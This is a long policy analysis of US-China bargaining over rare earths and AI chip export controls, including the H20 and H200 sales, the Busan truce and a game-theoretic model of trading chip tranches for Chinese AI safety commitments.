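By 2025 China could retaliate and seriously harm the United States. According to The National's *China extends pause on rare earth export curbs for two months* (2026), China refined 91 percent of the world's rare earths for magnets in 2024. These metals go into electric vehicles, wind turbines and weapons guidance systems. China also produces almost all of the world's primary gallium, which is used in semiconductors.

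In December 2024 China banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, in retaliation for the Biden administration's new controls on memory and chipmaking equipment. In April 2025, after Trump announced worldwide tariffs, China began requiring licences to export seven rare earths and the magnets made from them.

The first exchange involving chip controls concerned chip design software. In late May 2025, while Washington was complaining that Chinese rare earths were arriving too slowly, the Commerce Department told the leading suppliers, including Synopsys and Cadence, that they needed licences to sell this software to China. Negotiators agreed in London in June that China would approve more rare earth exports and the United States would remove some of its recent restrictions. The Commerce Department withdrew the software requirement in early July, about five weeks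 after imposing it, but China kept its licensing system for rare earth exports.

At the end of September BIS published the Affiliates Rule, which covers any foreign company at least half owned by listed organisations. Mondaq's *U.S.-China Trade Truce Extended Two Months* (2026) explains that BIS wanted to stop listed organisations from buying restricted goods through legally separate subsidiaries.

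On October 9 China announced much wider controls of its own. Antena 3's *China suspendă mai multe restricții în exportul de pământuri rare* (2025) reports that a company outside China would need a Chinese licence to export a product containing more than 0.1 percent Chinese material covered by the rule. The United States claims similar authority over foreign goods that contain American technology. Trump responded by threatening a 100 percent tariff and a ban on exports of critical software, according to Tom's Hardware's *China suspends rare-earth export control measures* (2025).

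Trump and Xi agreed to a one-year truce in Busan, South Korea, on October 30. The United States suspended the Affiliates Rule, and China suspended its October controls. The United States also halved its fentanyl tariffs, and Trump said China would resume buying American soybeans, as NDTV Profit's *China To Suspend Rare Earth Export Controls After Trump-Xi Meeting* (2025) reported. In November, China also suspended its ban on gallium, germanium and antimony exports.

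Most of these concessions undid measures that were only a few weeks old. The April licensing rules for rare earths stayed in force, as did the main American controls on chips and equipment. Washington did gain from the suspension of the gallium ban, because it kept the December 2024 controls that had provoked the ban. But China still prohibited exports of these minerals to American military users (Global Times, *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals*, 2026).

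### The truce and its deadlines

American officials could check the trade promises against customs records and ask companies whether their orders had arrived. A former senior US official told The National that the Treasury and the White House had tracked China's commitments since Busan, including purchases of farm goods and the position on GE engines and Boeing. The former official said some in the government believed China had "overpromised and underdelivered". In early November 2026, Bessent urged Vice Premier He Lifeng to carry out the Busan commitments "fully and immediately".

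Rare earth exports are harder to judge than soybean purchases, because China can suspend a control and still approve licences slowly. Overall export figures can also mislead. China's rare earth exports rose 75 percent from September to October 2025, but China did not suspend the October controls until November, so the suspension cannot explain the increase.

Despite the complaints, both governments extended the truce. In late September 2026 Bessent announced a two-month extension, to January 10, 2027. On November 9 China extended the suspension of its rare earth controls and some tariffs until the same date. The suspension of the gallium, germanium and antimony ban was still due to end on November 27.

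On November 16 the Commerce Department announced its restrictions on remote access to AI chips. The next day, China's Commerce Ministry said the restrictions ran counter to understandings between the two leaders and threatened countermeasures "if the US persists", according to The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions*. The restrictions did not end the US suspension of the Affiliates Rule, which is a different control, but Beijing seems to have expected broader restraint. If Washington traded a promise not to tighten controls for an AI safety commitment, the two governments would need to specify which controls the promise covered.

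The American rule took effect on November 19, eight days before China's suspended mineral ban was due to return. China could have retaliated by letting the ban return, but on November 24 it extended the suspension to January 27, 2027, according to The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026). A few days earlier, Alicia Garcia Herrero, chief Asia-Pacific economist at the bank Natixis, had offered a reason for such restraint in The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. She said Beijing blamed the latest curbs on divisions in the Trump administration and therefore wanted to preserve its relationship with the president.

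Beijing can still threaten to restrict mineral exports. Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund, an American think tank, points out in VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) that China has only suspended some restrictions on the United States and kept its general licensing system. The day after the extension, Washington announced plans for a 20 percent tariff on China over excess manufacturing capacity, and China reserved the right to respond. If the governments do not extend the truce again, the Affiliates Rule and China's October rare earth controls could both return after January 10, more than two weeks before China's suspension of its mineral export ban ends.

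### The H20 and H200 decisions

Washington has also eased chip controls in exchange for money. Nvidia designed the H20, a less powerful chip for the Chinese market, to comply with the 2023 limits. The Trump administration began requiring a licence for it in April 2025 but said in July that it would allow sales again. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick linked the reversal to the agreement on rare earth magnets. In August, Nvidia and its American rival AMD agreed to give the government 15 percent of their revenue from certain AI chips sold in China, including the H20.

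In December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the much more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers if the United States received 25 percent. BIS issued the licensing conditions in January 2026. The government also imposed a 25 percent tariff on these chips when they enter the United States from Taiwan on their way to China, which gave it a way to collect its share.

Neither arrangement required a safety commitment from Beijing. The US government receives nothing unless Chinese companies buy the chips, and by November 2026 they had ordered few H200s. A Chinese company can already apply for H200s through an American exporter without a safety commitment from Beijing, at a price that may include the tariff. If Washington now asked Beijing for a safety commitment, it would have to offer better terms or first withdraw the existing ones.

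| Exchange | What Washington conceded | What it received | How it could check | How long it held |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip-design software, July 2025 | Withdrew a licence requirement about five weeks old | A promise of faster rare earth approvals | Customs data and company reports | About three months until China announced wider controls |
| Busan truce, November 2025 | Suspended the Affiliates Rule and lowered tariffs | Suspension of China's October controls and its ban on gallium, germanium and antimony; a promise to buy soybeans | Tracking by the Treasury and White House | Over a year by late November 2026, with complaints about delivery |
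| H20, August 2025 | Allowed licensed sales to resume | 15 percent of sales revenue | Company sales records | Few sales before the H200 decision overtook it |
| H200, January 2026 | Reviewed sales case by case | 25 percent, through a tariff | Customs records | Still in force in November 2026, with few orders |

### What is different about AI

China had strategic reasons to arm Pakistan, a long-standing partner and a rival of India. It has less to gain from helping terrorists obtain dangerous AI models, so the missile record may understate how well it would keep an AI nonproliferation commitment. But most of the missile sellers were state companies, and Beijing still claimed not to know about some of their sales. To keep an AI commitment, it would have to restrain private developers that publish their models to win customers, even when those models might be more dangerous to the United States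 than to China.

An AI agreement would leave much less time to establish a violation. The United States took nine months, from November 1992 to August 1993, to conclude that China had sent M-11 equipment to Pakistan. Evidence of a secret training run might take as long to assemble, but Chinese AI models are thought to trail American ones by only three to six months.

The United States could end the satellite business by refusing the next licence, but it could not take back what Chinese engineers had learned from Americans about rocket failures. Of the possible AI concessions, remote access would be about as easy to end, and chipmaking equipment would give China the most lasting gains.

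The Busan truce is easier to enforce than an AI agreement would be, because each government can quickly restore the restriction it suspended. American manufacturers also notice when rare earths do not arrive and have a commercial reason to complain to Washington. If a Chinese laboratory skipped a promised safety test on a model it used only internally, no American company would have a similar reason to notice or complain.

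## Would the exchange reward pressure and weaken Washington's later position?

Trading chips for safety commitments could weaken Washington in later negotiations in two ways. If Washington rewards safety measures, Beijing may withhold measures it would otherwise have taken for its own sake to extract concessions. The chips could also make China stronger, so that it needs the next shipment less and demands more for its next commitment. The first risk depends mostly on which measures Washington rewards, and the second on what it lets China buy.

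### Paying for cooperation that Beijing might give anyway

Beijing has already made several AI commitments without relief from the chip controls. China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* (2026), a student essay by Charlie Andrade, begins with Xi and President Biden's agreement in Lima in November 2024 that a human being, not AI, should decide whether to use a nuclear weapon. The alert channel and the promise on military decisions that Bessent announced followed in 2026. Andrade attributes such cooperation to "shared exposure", meaning that neither government benefits if AI causes a catastrophe in the other's country.

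Beijing gives up little by making these commitments, because none of them lets American officials check anything inside China or stops a Chinese company from publishing a model. A promise to withhold dangerous open-weight models would be harder for Beijing to make, because Chinese companies use free models to win customers and much of the harm from dangerous ones might fall on the West. So there is good evidence that Beijing will make easy promises without getting anything in return, but not that it will make harder ones.

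A hypothetical example shows when a concession makes sense. Suppose that China would lose 3 by withholding one model's weights, and that the added safety is worth 2 to China and 4 to the United States. China would not withhold them on its own, even though the combined benefit of 6 exceeds its loss of 3. A concession worth slightly more than 1 to China would change its decision, and the United States would come out ahead if it lost less than 4 by making the concession. But if the added safety were worth 3.5 to China, it would withhold the weights anyway, and the United States would gain nothing from the concession.

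Washington cannot observe how much Beijing wants safety, and Beijing has a reason to understate it. *Economic Rewards versus Economic Sanctions in International Relations*, which uses game theory to compare the two, finds that a country offered rewards can bluff to get larger ones. A country threatened with sanctions can also bluff to deter them. Sanctions do at least as well as rewards when each side knows the other's preferences, but rewards can do better when the sides lack that knowledge. The risk of bluffing therefore does not rule out a reward by itself.

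Beijing could go further and create a problem so that it can ask for a reward for ending it. In *The Power of Positive Sanctions* (1971), the political scientist David Baldwin gives the example of someone who wants his companion to row, so he starts tipping the boat and offers to stop if the companion rows. The offer looks like a reward only because he is already tipping the boat. Similarly, Beijing could suspend safety talks or tolerate worrying model releases, then ask for chips in return for changing course. But it could not easily threaten to let a company release a model that endangered China as much as the United States.

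In *The trouble with carrots* (1999), the political scientist Daniel Drezner compares how Washington handled such pressure from the two Koreas. In 1971 the United States promised South Korea $1.5 billion in military aid over five years, partly to calm its fears about a withdrawal of American troops. Seoul pursued nuclear weapons anyway. In December 1975 it asked for another $1.5 billion in loans while American negotiators were urging it to give up a plant that could produce material for a bomb. Drezner argues that agreeing would have rewarded the secret weapons programme. Washington refused, and reportedly threatened to stop $275 million in loans and $227 million in loan guarantees. Seoul cancelled the plant in January 1976.

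North Korea gained more from its pressure. In March 1993 it announced that it would leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and over the next 18 months it repeatedly signalled that it would stay in return for a package of benefits. Washington first threatened sanctions, but it had no trade or aid to cut off. Washington eventually agreed to provide benefits that included fuel oil and Western investment in two civilian reactors, partly in return for North Korea staying in a treaty it had already joined.

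China is a rival of the United States, as North Korea was, and unlike South Korea it does not depend on American protection. Its behaviour has been more mixed than North Korea's. Its delegation to Geneva in 2024 wanted the export controls lifted, but Beijing accepted the 2026 commitments without that concession.

For now, Washington protects itself by keeping export controls out of the AI dialogue. In *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), the economist Thomas Schelling explained that some threats work only if a negotiator can attach them to another negotiation, so a restricted agenda can block them. If two countries' negotiators are authorized to discuss only the tariffs on cheese and cars, neither can get better terms by threatening to raise a tariff on something else. Once chips were on the AI agenda, Beijing could bring them up at every later meeting about safety.

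Keeping chips and safety apart would also rule out the worthwhile trade in the example above. Schelling points out that when only one side can carry out a task, the two sides can share the burden only through a concession on another subject. As a compromise, Washington could ease controls only in exchange for commitments that go beyond existing Chinese rules and that outsiders can check. It would say from the start that it will never trade chips for the alert channel or the exchange of testing methods. Washington would still have to guess which of the expensive measures Beijing planned to take anyway.

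### How the chips could change the next negotiation

In *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power* (1996), the political scientist James Fearon studied concessions that make the recipient stronger. In his model, two states divide a territory. In each period, one proposes a new division, and the other accepts it or goes to war. The odds of winning depend on how much land each state held in the previous period, so a state that gives up land today will be weaker when it faces the next demand.

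In the model, the threatened state gives up territory in small pieces, because no single piece is worth a war. But it gives up much less at a time than it would if land had no effect on military power. Suppose that the state's losses from a war would equal what the whole territory yields in one period, that it values the next period at 90 percent of the present one, and that its chance of winning equals its share of the land. It would then concede 1 percent of the territory in each period, compared with 10 percent at once if land had no effect on its strength.

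How far the concessions go depends on how much strength the territory provides. If an additional 1 percent of the territory raises a state's chance of winning by more than 1 percentage point, the stronger state keeps gaining until the weaker one has little or nothing left. If the effect is smaller, the concessions stop at a roughly equal division.

Sudden jumps in power are more dangerous. A state may fight rather than hand over land across a river or a mountain range if the land would give its new owner a large military advantage. Both states might be better off if the new owner promised not to use that advantage, but Fearon explains that the promise would not be credible.

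A chip deal differs from Fearon's model in several ways. If talks fail, the export controls stay in place and no war follows. Chips become outdated, unlike land. The United States would also earn money from the sales and keep its existing computing power, although American customers might wait longer for new chips. But every chip China receives improves its position if talks fail, and in Fearon's model that is the source of the stronger state's bargaining power.

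Whether a concession counts as a small piece depends on what it is compared with. One million H200s would equal about 4 percent of the American production that IFP forecast for 2026, but more than Huawei's entire output that year by any of the estimates above. The comparison with Huawei matters more for the next negotiation because it indicates how badly China would still want American chips. The H200s would quickly lose relative value, so they would strengthen China for only a few years. EUV lithography tools come closest to the land across the river, because they would let China make better chips for itself and so remove much of its reason to keep later promises. Remote access would add the least to China's bargaining power because Washington could end it.

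Drezner expects such worries to prevent most offers between rivals. A government is most eager to accept a reward from a country it expects to clash with often, but that country has the most reason to fear strengthening it. In the late 1980s, for example, American officials did not give large amounts of aid to Mikhail Gorbachev's Soviet Union, partly because they feared that an economic recovery would restart the Cold War. Drezner concludes that governments usually threaten a rival first and offer a reward only when the threat has failed. The chip controls do not fit this sequence neatly. Washington imposed them to slow China down, not to obtain a safety promise, so their failure to produce one is weak evidence of whether a threat would work.

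Rewards can also increase the giver's power. Washington could put pressure on South Korea in 1975 because it had already lent the country so much. Baldwin makes the general point that once a recipient has come to expect a reward, the giver can threaten to withhold it. If Chinese companies served their customers from rented American chips, Beijing would risk disrupting those services by breaking its promise. H200 sales would create some dependence too, if Chinese laboratories kept writing software for Nvidia chips. Sales of chipmaking equipment would mostly reduce China's dependence, although China would still need parts and maintenance.

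### Using the leverage before it fades

Supporters of an exchange can answer that waiting would weaken Washington too. China Focus takes three conditions for economic leverage from the political scientist William Norris. The country applying pressure must need the trade less than its target does, the target must be unable to buy the same thing elsewhere, and the demand must be small enough for the target to accept.

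The United States meets the first condition only in part, because China can retaliate by restricting rare earth exports. It may soon stop meeting the second for the H200, if Huawei can get enough memory to make the Ascend 960 in large numbers. A modest exchange is more likely to meet the third. Beijing treats technological self-reliance as a national goal and is very unlikely to give it up for chips, but it could promise to withhold a few dangerous models without doing so.

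Washington's leverage extends beyond the H200, however. If McGuire is right that Nvidia's lead over Huawei will widen, the United States will have something more valuable to offer in 2028 than it has now. Its leverage from EUV tools should last even longer, since China is probably years from building its own. The argument about fading leverage therefore supports trading H200s soon, but not equipment.

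Washington adopted the controls mainly to slow China's military modernisation, and if they do, they are valuable without any deal. Supporters can also argue that leverage is worthless if Washington never uses it, but that would be true only if the controls had no use outside negotiations. Washington can also lose leverage if Beijing's expectations rise, regardless of what Chinese factories can produce. Baldwin defines a reward as an improvement on what the recipient expected, so a $100 bonus is no reward to someone who expected $200. Trump's remarks about later Blackwell sales could raise Beijing's expectations and so make a smaller concession less of a reward.

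Baldwin gives a further reason to consider rewards. A country whose threat fails must carry it out or lose credibility, but it has to deliver a promised reward only if the offer succeeds. Baldwin infers that rewards make more sense when success is unlikely, as it often is between rivals. If Beijing turned down an offer of chips, Washington would keep both the chips and the controls. But Schelling notes that proposing a bargain can reveal how eager one is, and Beijing might treat a rejected offer as the starting point for the next round.

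Baldwin also expects threats to make the other side less cooperative on other subjects and in later years, and rewards to do the opposite. His Cold War example is that American sanctions against communist countries made it harder to cooperate with them on trade and air pollution. These are hypotheses, and the Shenzhen summit does not fit them well, since it went ahead despite the new limits on remote access.

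Drezner provides some evidence that rewards can work with undemocratic governments. His data set covers 191 American attempts between 1950 and 1992 to win concessions by offering economic or military aid or threatening to cut it off. Washington offered a reward in 68 of these attempts. It succeeded in 26 of the 30 involving democracies (87 percent) and 25 of the 38 involving non-democracies (66 percent). Drezner thinks democracies are easier partners because outsiders can learn more about what they do and because their leaders suffer politically for breaking promises.

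A success rate of 66 percent is probably too optimistic for China, because Washington chose when to make these offers and presumably made more of them where it expected agreement. It also offered aid rather than advanced technology, often to countries much weaker than China. The figures do not show how long the concessions lasted, but they do contradict the idea that rewards to undemocratic governments usually fail.

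### Dividing the exchange into small steps

Schelling shows how two parties who do not trust each other can still make an exchange. Suppose each agrees to give $1 million to the Red Cross if the other does. After one pays, the other may not. If they divide the sum into many small payments and take turns, neither risks more than one payment. Each also has a reason to continue, because if he stops, the other will too.

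Washington could split a sale of one million H200s into quarterly tranches of 250,000 and license each tranche only if China had kept its promise up to that point. The two governments could also start with something smaller, such as limited remote access in exchange for published test results on one model. Schelling recommends such practice bargains because they let each side show that it values the later ones.

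Washington has to be able to see whether China is meeting the conditions. When a harmful act is hard to observe or prevent, Schelling suggests punishing a visible act instead, such as carrying a weapon, even if that act does no harm in itself. In an AI agreement, Washington could stop a tranche of export relief because China had refused an inspection or failed to publish a test report, without having to prove that a laboratory had secretly trained a forbidden model.

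A chip agreement should also state in advance the size of each tranche and what would reduce it. In 1950 the American agency that ran the Marshall Plan announced it would give more aid to countries with sound policies and less to others. But it had not set a normal amount for each country, so nobody could have checked whether it had raised or cut a country's aid, and this made the announcement hard to believe.

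Small penalties are often more believable than large ones. A country that receives aid may doubt a threat to end the programme if ending it would plainly hurt both sides, but it will probably believe that the donor will cut a little aid each time funds are misused. Washington could, for instance, deduct 50,000 chips for a late report and cancel the whole exchange only if a Chinese company published a forbidden model. If cancellation were the only penalty, Beijing could commit a series of small violations, each too minor to justify it.

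Small steps protect Washington from losing much at once, but Fearon's model suggests that they also make each step easy to concede. They help only if Washington is willing to withhold a tranche. A president might release 250,000 chips despite a disputed inspection because no single tranche would seem worth a crisis, and after a year China would have the full million.

### An illustrative model of compliance

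A simple model shows how much the next tranche could persuade China to do. It illustrates the incentives and does not predict Chinese behaviour. In each period, three things happen:

1. Washington grants a benefit worth b to China.
2. China either complies, which costs it c, or cheats and saves c.
3. If China cheats, Washington catches it with probability p and ends the deal permanently.

China cares less about the next period than this one, and it cannot be sure that Washington will continue the exchange even if China complies. Let x be China's discount factor multiplied by the chance that Washington continues. A discount factor of 0.9 means that China values a benefit in the next period at 90 percent of the same benefit today. With that discount factor, x is 0.9 if Washington is certain to continue. If the chance is 70 percent, x is 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63.

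The highest cost that China would accept follows in four steps:

1. China gains b − c in every period in which it complies. Counting each later period at x times the value of the one before, the whole deal is worth V = (b − c)/(1 − x).
2. Cheating once saves c. It also creates a probability p of losing the rest of the deal, which is worth xV today, so the expected loss is xpV.
3. China complies if the saving is no greater than the expected loss: c ≤ xp(b − c)/(1 − x).
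4. Multiplying both sides by 1 − x and moving every term with c to the left gives c(1 − x + xp) ≤ bxp, so **c ≤ b·xp/(1 − x + xp)**.

The table applies this limit to three cases. In the last column, each tranche is worth 100 to China and compliance costs it 50.

| Chance of catching a violation (p) | Weight on the next period (x) | Highest cost China would accept | If b = 100 and c = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
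| 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.82b | China complies: cheating saves 50 but loses 225 on average |
| 0.5 | 0.63 | 0.46b | China cheats: it saves 50 and loses about 43 on average |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.47b | China cheats: it saves 50 and loses 45 on average |

A 30 percent chance that Washington will abandon the deal does about as much damage as cutting the chance of detection from 50 to 10 percent. Better inspections would therefore achieve much less if Beijing doubted that Washington would keep its commitments.

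In the model, Washington must also offer more for a promise that is hard to check. If China promised to withhold dangerous open-weight models, Washington would almost certainly notice a violation. With p at 1 and x at 0.9, China would accept a burden of up to 0.9b. For a limit on secret training, p might be closer to 0.1, and Washington would have to offer nearly twice as much to persuade China to accept the same burden.

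Washington would do better if China had to comply before receiving each tranche, because China could no longer take a tranche and immediately cheat. Suppose Washington either catches a violation before delivery or never catches it, and reliably delivers each tranche in the same period that China complies. The limit would then rise from 0.82b to 0.91b in the first case in the table, and from 0.46b to 0.73b in the second. But China would have to comply first and trust Washington to deliver afterwards.

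A longer-lasting agreement makes compliance easier. But Fearon argues in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (1998) that governments have more reason to hold out for better terms when they expect to live with an agreement for a long time, so they may take longer to reach one. Delay would be a problem for AI, because a particular dangerous capability may reach Chinese laboratories within months.

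Some of the model's assumptions favor Washington. It treats each tranche as equally valuable to China, but Huawei's growing output and the American chips already delivered would make later tranches less valuable. If the value of a tranche fell from 100 to 60 and stayed there, the highest acceptable cost in the first case would fall from 82 to about 49. China would then stop complying with a commitment that cost it 50. To prevent this, Washington would have to offer better chips over time, which would strengthen China further.

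Other assumptions are pessimistic. The cost c is what remains after subtracting any benefit China gets from its own safety measures. If Chinese leaders came to fear dangerous models more, c would fall and a smaller reward would be enough, and if c fell to zero, China would comply without any chips.

### Why one large delivery would fail

If Washington delivered all the chips at the beginning, China would receive no further benefit in later periods. In the formula, b would be zero, and so would the highest cost China would accept. China could keep the chips whether or not it complied, so if Washington caught it cheating, China would lose only an agreement that had become a burden.

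According to Drezner, the 1994 deal with North Korea gave the country fuel oil and investment for its reactors but put off the key inspections of its nuclear sites until around the turn of the century. By late 1998 there were signs that North Korea would break the agreement. If Washington had held back more of these benefits until the inspectors arrived, North Korea would have had more to lose by refusing them.

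A fixed series of tranches has a milder form of the problem. Once China has received the last tranche, it can gain no more chips by complying. If Washington foresees this, it has little reason to send that tranche, and if China expects Washington to withhold it, China has less reason to comply before then. An open-ended arrangement would avoid a known final step. Each year's licences could depend on China's compliance the year before, for as long as China wanted American chips and Washington was willing to sell them.

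### What snapback can recover

Snapback could stop future shipments or end remote access, but it could not take back delivered chips, engineers' know-how or published model weights.

The longer Washington took to discover a violation, the more hardware it would be unable to recover. Suppose it sent 250,000 H200s at the start of each quarter, and China broke its promise just after the first delivery. If Washington found out within a month, China would have 250,000 chips. If it took nine months, as in the M-11 case, China would have 750,000, and the last tranche would be about to ship. In the model, a country that cheats in every period receives an average of two tranches before Washington catches it if p, the chance of detection in each period, is 0.5, and ten if p is 0.1. This assumes that Washington does not leave the deal for another reason.

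Smaller tranches do not solve this if Washington sends them more often. Delivering 125,000 chips every six weeks would give China about the same number over nine months as larger, less frequent shipments. When violations take a long time to discover, Washington has to deliver more slowly or choose a promise it can check faster.

Expiring hardware licences could extend snapback to chips already in China, but only after engineers build the secure devices they require and Beijing agrees to their use.

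Someone also has to declare the violation. Schelling warns that once a threat has failed to prevent an act, both sides may want to avoid the punishment and will use any room for judgment to do so. American officials did this in the missile cases by delaying findings or waiving sanctions. Washington could reduce the temptation by requiring a new certificate of Chinese compliance for each tranche, so that deliveries would stop if officials did nothing. But a dispute within the American government could then interrupt deliveries even when China had kept its promise. If Beijing expected such interruptions, x would fall and compliance would become less attractive.

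## Would Beijing want the offer and trust it to last?

Whether China would want the exchange depends heavily on which hardware Washington offers. In August 2025 Chinese officials told experts in Washington that, as part of a trade deal, they wanted the United States to relax the controls that kept China from getting high-bandwidth memory, a chip component, according to a Financial Times report carried by Deccan Herald. Less than two weeks earlier, China's internet regulator had summoned Nvidia over possible backdoors in its H20, a finished chip that Washington had just agreed to let Chinese companies buy.

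### The chips Beijing has held back

A backdoor is a hidden way for an outsider to spy on a device or control it. The Cyberspace Administration of China pointed to calls in Congress for location tracking in exported chips. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors, and the regulator published no technical evidence at the time. Chinese officials then discouraged companies from buying the H20, especially for government work. In October 2025 Mint's *Donald Trump set to pitch Nvidia's super-duper AI chips to Xi Jinping* described de facto Chinese restrictions on Nvidia's advanced processors. China's Commerce Ministry justified them on national security grounds, as Washington justifies its own controls.

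The accusation may have been partly tactical, since it also helped Huawei. But it complicates verification whether or not Beijing believes it. Location checks and expiring hardware licences would make exported chips safer for Washington to sell, but they are similar to the functions the regulator complained about.

Beijing was also slow to accept the H200, which is about six times as powerful as the H20, according to Goel's *China allows limited Nvidia H200 shipments*. The Trump administration licensed nearly 900,000 advanced AI chips from Nvidia and AMD for Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026, according to a House committee count reported in *Cum a avut acces China la cipurile Nvidia pentru inteligența artificială*. Few of the chips arrived at first. In July Beijing told companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could buy some H200s. Each had to state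 how many it wanted and why, and the total might stay below 200,000, according to The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026).

ByteDance and Tencent then received about 10,000 H200s each. China's main economic planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission, had to approve every purchase, and regulators wanted companies to keep most of their American allowance in Hong Kong, outside the mainland's customs border. The city has little data-centre capacity for the chips. Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries* calculates that one company's allowance of 100,000 H200s would need 12,500 servers drawing about 10 kilowatts each, or 125 megawatts. That is more than a fifth of the capacity of all Hong Kong's data centres.

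Sales picked up in the autumn. Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H200's generation in the quarter that ended on October 25, according to Izvestia.kiev.ua's *Nvidia повністю перекриває експорт потужних процесорів штучного інтелекту до Китаю*. At an assumed price of $30,000 each, that would be about 80,000 H200s. These sales are hard to reconcile with Bessent's remark in November about "a paucity of orders", though they were still less than a tenth of what Washington had licensed.

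Trump said in May that China had not approved the H200 because "they chose not to" and wanted to develop their own chips. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026), by the research assistants Zhang Ao, Yu Yue and Li Ziyi, argues that this confuses cause and effect, and that the American conditions deterred China. The chips had to pass through the United States for testing, which raised fears of tampering, and the US government took a share of the revenue.

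Both explanations are probably partly right, but the timing favours Trump's. Chinese officials were already discouraging purchases of the H20 in 2025, before the testing rule existed. They let H200s in a year later. The American conditions had not changed, but the need for computing power to train new models had grown, and most Chinese laboratories still use Nvidia's chips for training. Feng (2026), in *Game-changer?*, reports that analysts think Beijing wanted to "temporarily ease the training bottleneck" while keeping its focus on self-sufficiency.

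### How much China still needs American chips

The research firm TrendForce forecasts that Chinese suppliers, led by Huawei and Cambricon, will take nearly 80 percent of China's AI server market in 2026, with the share of Nvidia, AMD and other foreign suppliers falling from 34 percent in 2025 to 21 percent. The Korea Times' *Why US chip controls took a back seat at Xi-Trump summit* (2026) cites these figures to explain why Beijing had stopped pressing Washington to lift the controls. Chinese chips made up just over 41 percent of domestic AI accelerator shipments in 2025 according to the Fudan paper, well below the 66 percent that TrendForce's figures imply for that year. The Fudan figure counts chips and TrendForce's counts servers, which may explain some of the difference.

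Huawei would gain market share even if customers preferred Nvidia's H200, because American controls and Beijing's own limits both keep Nvidia out. Its growing share therefore does not prove that Chinese companies have enough chips. It is better evidence that the Chinese government has chosen to accept a shortage now in return for a home market where Huawei can sell everything it makes.

The quality of Chinese models makes that choice easier. China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026) cites a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate that the best Chinese models trailed their American rivals by about 3 percent on benchmark scores in October 2026, down from about 9 percent in May and 15 percent earlier in the year. Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese technology at the Brookings Institution, told The Korea Times that the biggest change since 2022 was China's growing confidence in making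 its own chips. He found it strange that the controls had become less prominent in the talks, because Xi had regularly raised them with Biden.

New controls still provoke Beijing. After the November rule on remote access, Dexter Roberts of the Atlantic Council, another American think tank, said export controls upset Chinese leaders more than almost anything except perhaps Taiwan, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs force Xi Jinping to weigh response before Trump summit* (2026). Paul Triolo expected Beijing to treat any new control as a violation of the Busan truce and retaliate with wider limits on rare earths.

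Chan and Roberts can both be right if Beijing has adapted to the old controls but fears new ones. China has had four years to plan around the 2022 limits, but companies cannot prepare for rules that BIS has not yet written. If this explanation is right, Beijing may value a promise not to tighten the controls more than a shipment of H200s, but recent events have discredited that promise more than any other.

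### Why memory and machines are more attractive

Chinese officials asked for high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in 2025, probably because imported memory helps Huawei make AI chips, whereas an imported H200 can replace a Huawei chip. The Financial Times reported that the officials were concerned about the effect of the memory controls on companies such as Huawei that were developing their own AI chips.

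HBM relief would not suit CXMT, which wants to sell Huawei the same memory and would face better products from Samsung and other foreign makers. Beijing limits H200s to protect Huawei, and it might limit foreign HBM to protect CXMT. For now, though, Chinese factories make so little HBM that imports would displace hardly any of it. Beijing's interest should be strongest while Huawei's stockpile of foreign HBM is running out and CXMT cannot yet replace it. But China's request for HBM relief is more than a year old, and neither government has said that China repeated it in the 2026 AI talks.

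The public record of these talks contains no Chinese request for chipmaking equipment, so its appeal to Beijing is an inference. EUV lithography tools fit a policy of self-reliance better than any other concession. No Chinese company can yet make them, so imports would take no sales from a domestic producer, and the chips made with them would be Chinese. Older DUV tools fit less clearly, because some Chinese companies are trying to build their own and need customers.

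Washington therefore has the strongest grounds for withholding the concessions that Beijing has most reason to want. Chipmaking equipment would be the hardest concession to take back, while Beijing already declines most of the finished chips on offer.

### What Chinese companies want

Chinese AI companies have different interests. They are competing with one another and with American labs now, and a strong domestic chip industry in 2030 would be of little use to them if they lost their customers in 2027. Share prices reflected this difference the day after Washington announced the limits on remote access. The AI developers MiniMax and Z.ai fell by as much as 6.5 and 6.8 percent respectively, while the chipmaker SMIC rose by as much as 9 percent because investors expected more demand for Chinese chips.

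Rented computing power is probably the concession these developers would like best. Before the rule, the Institute for Progress had forecast that overseas data centres would provide nearly a third of China's advanced computing power by the end of 2027, and smuggled chips another 7 percent, according to The Straits Times' *China's Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* (2026). A laboratory can use rented chips without asking the planning commission to approve an import. The state gets much less, because the chips stay abroad under American rules, Huawei loses orders, and Washington can end the access at short notice.

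China's AI laboratories would bear most of the burden of a safety commitment, because they would have to withhold their best open-weight models, publish test results or admit inspectors. Huawei would be the first to benefit if Washington eased controls on memory, and SMIC if it eased controls on equipment. The laboratories could eventually buy more domestic chips, but they would have to make their concessions first. Beijing could order them to comply, as it has ordered them to limit their purchases of Nvidia chips, but this would be easier if the deal also benefited them directly, for instance through a quota of H200s reserved for training.

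### Would Beijing see relief as a favour?

Chinese officials describe the controls as a wrong that Washington should correct. On November 17, 2026, Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun called the new rule "a typical act of economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction", meaning that the United States was imposing its law on trade between other countries. Global Times' *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China's access to AI chips* also quotes him saying that Washington "unreasonably suppresses" China's high-tech industries.

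The Commerce Ministry made a similar complaint in its statement that day. It said the United States had stretched the concept of national security too far (泛化国家安全概念) and departed from the "important consensus" reached by the two presidents (背离两国元首达成的重要共识). It asked Washington to return to "the right track" of settling differences through consultation, in the English version in Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors*. If the controls are an abuse, easing them restores what China was owed and does not entitle Washington to a safety commitment in return.

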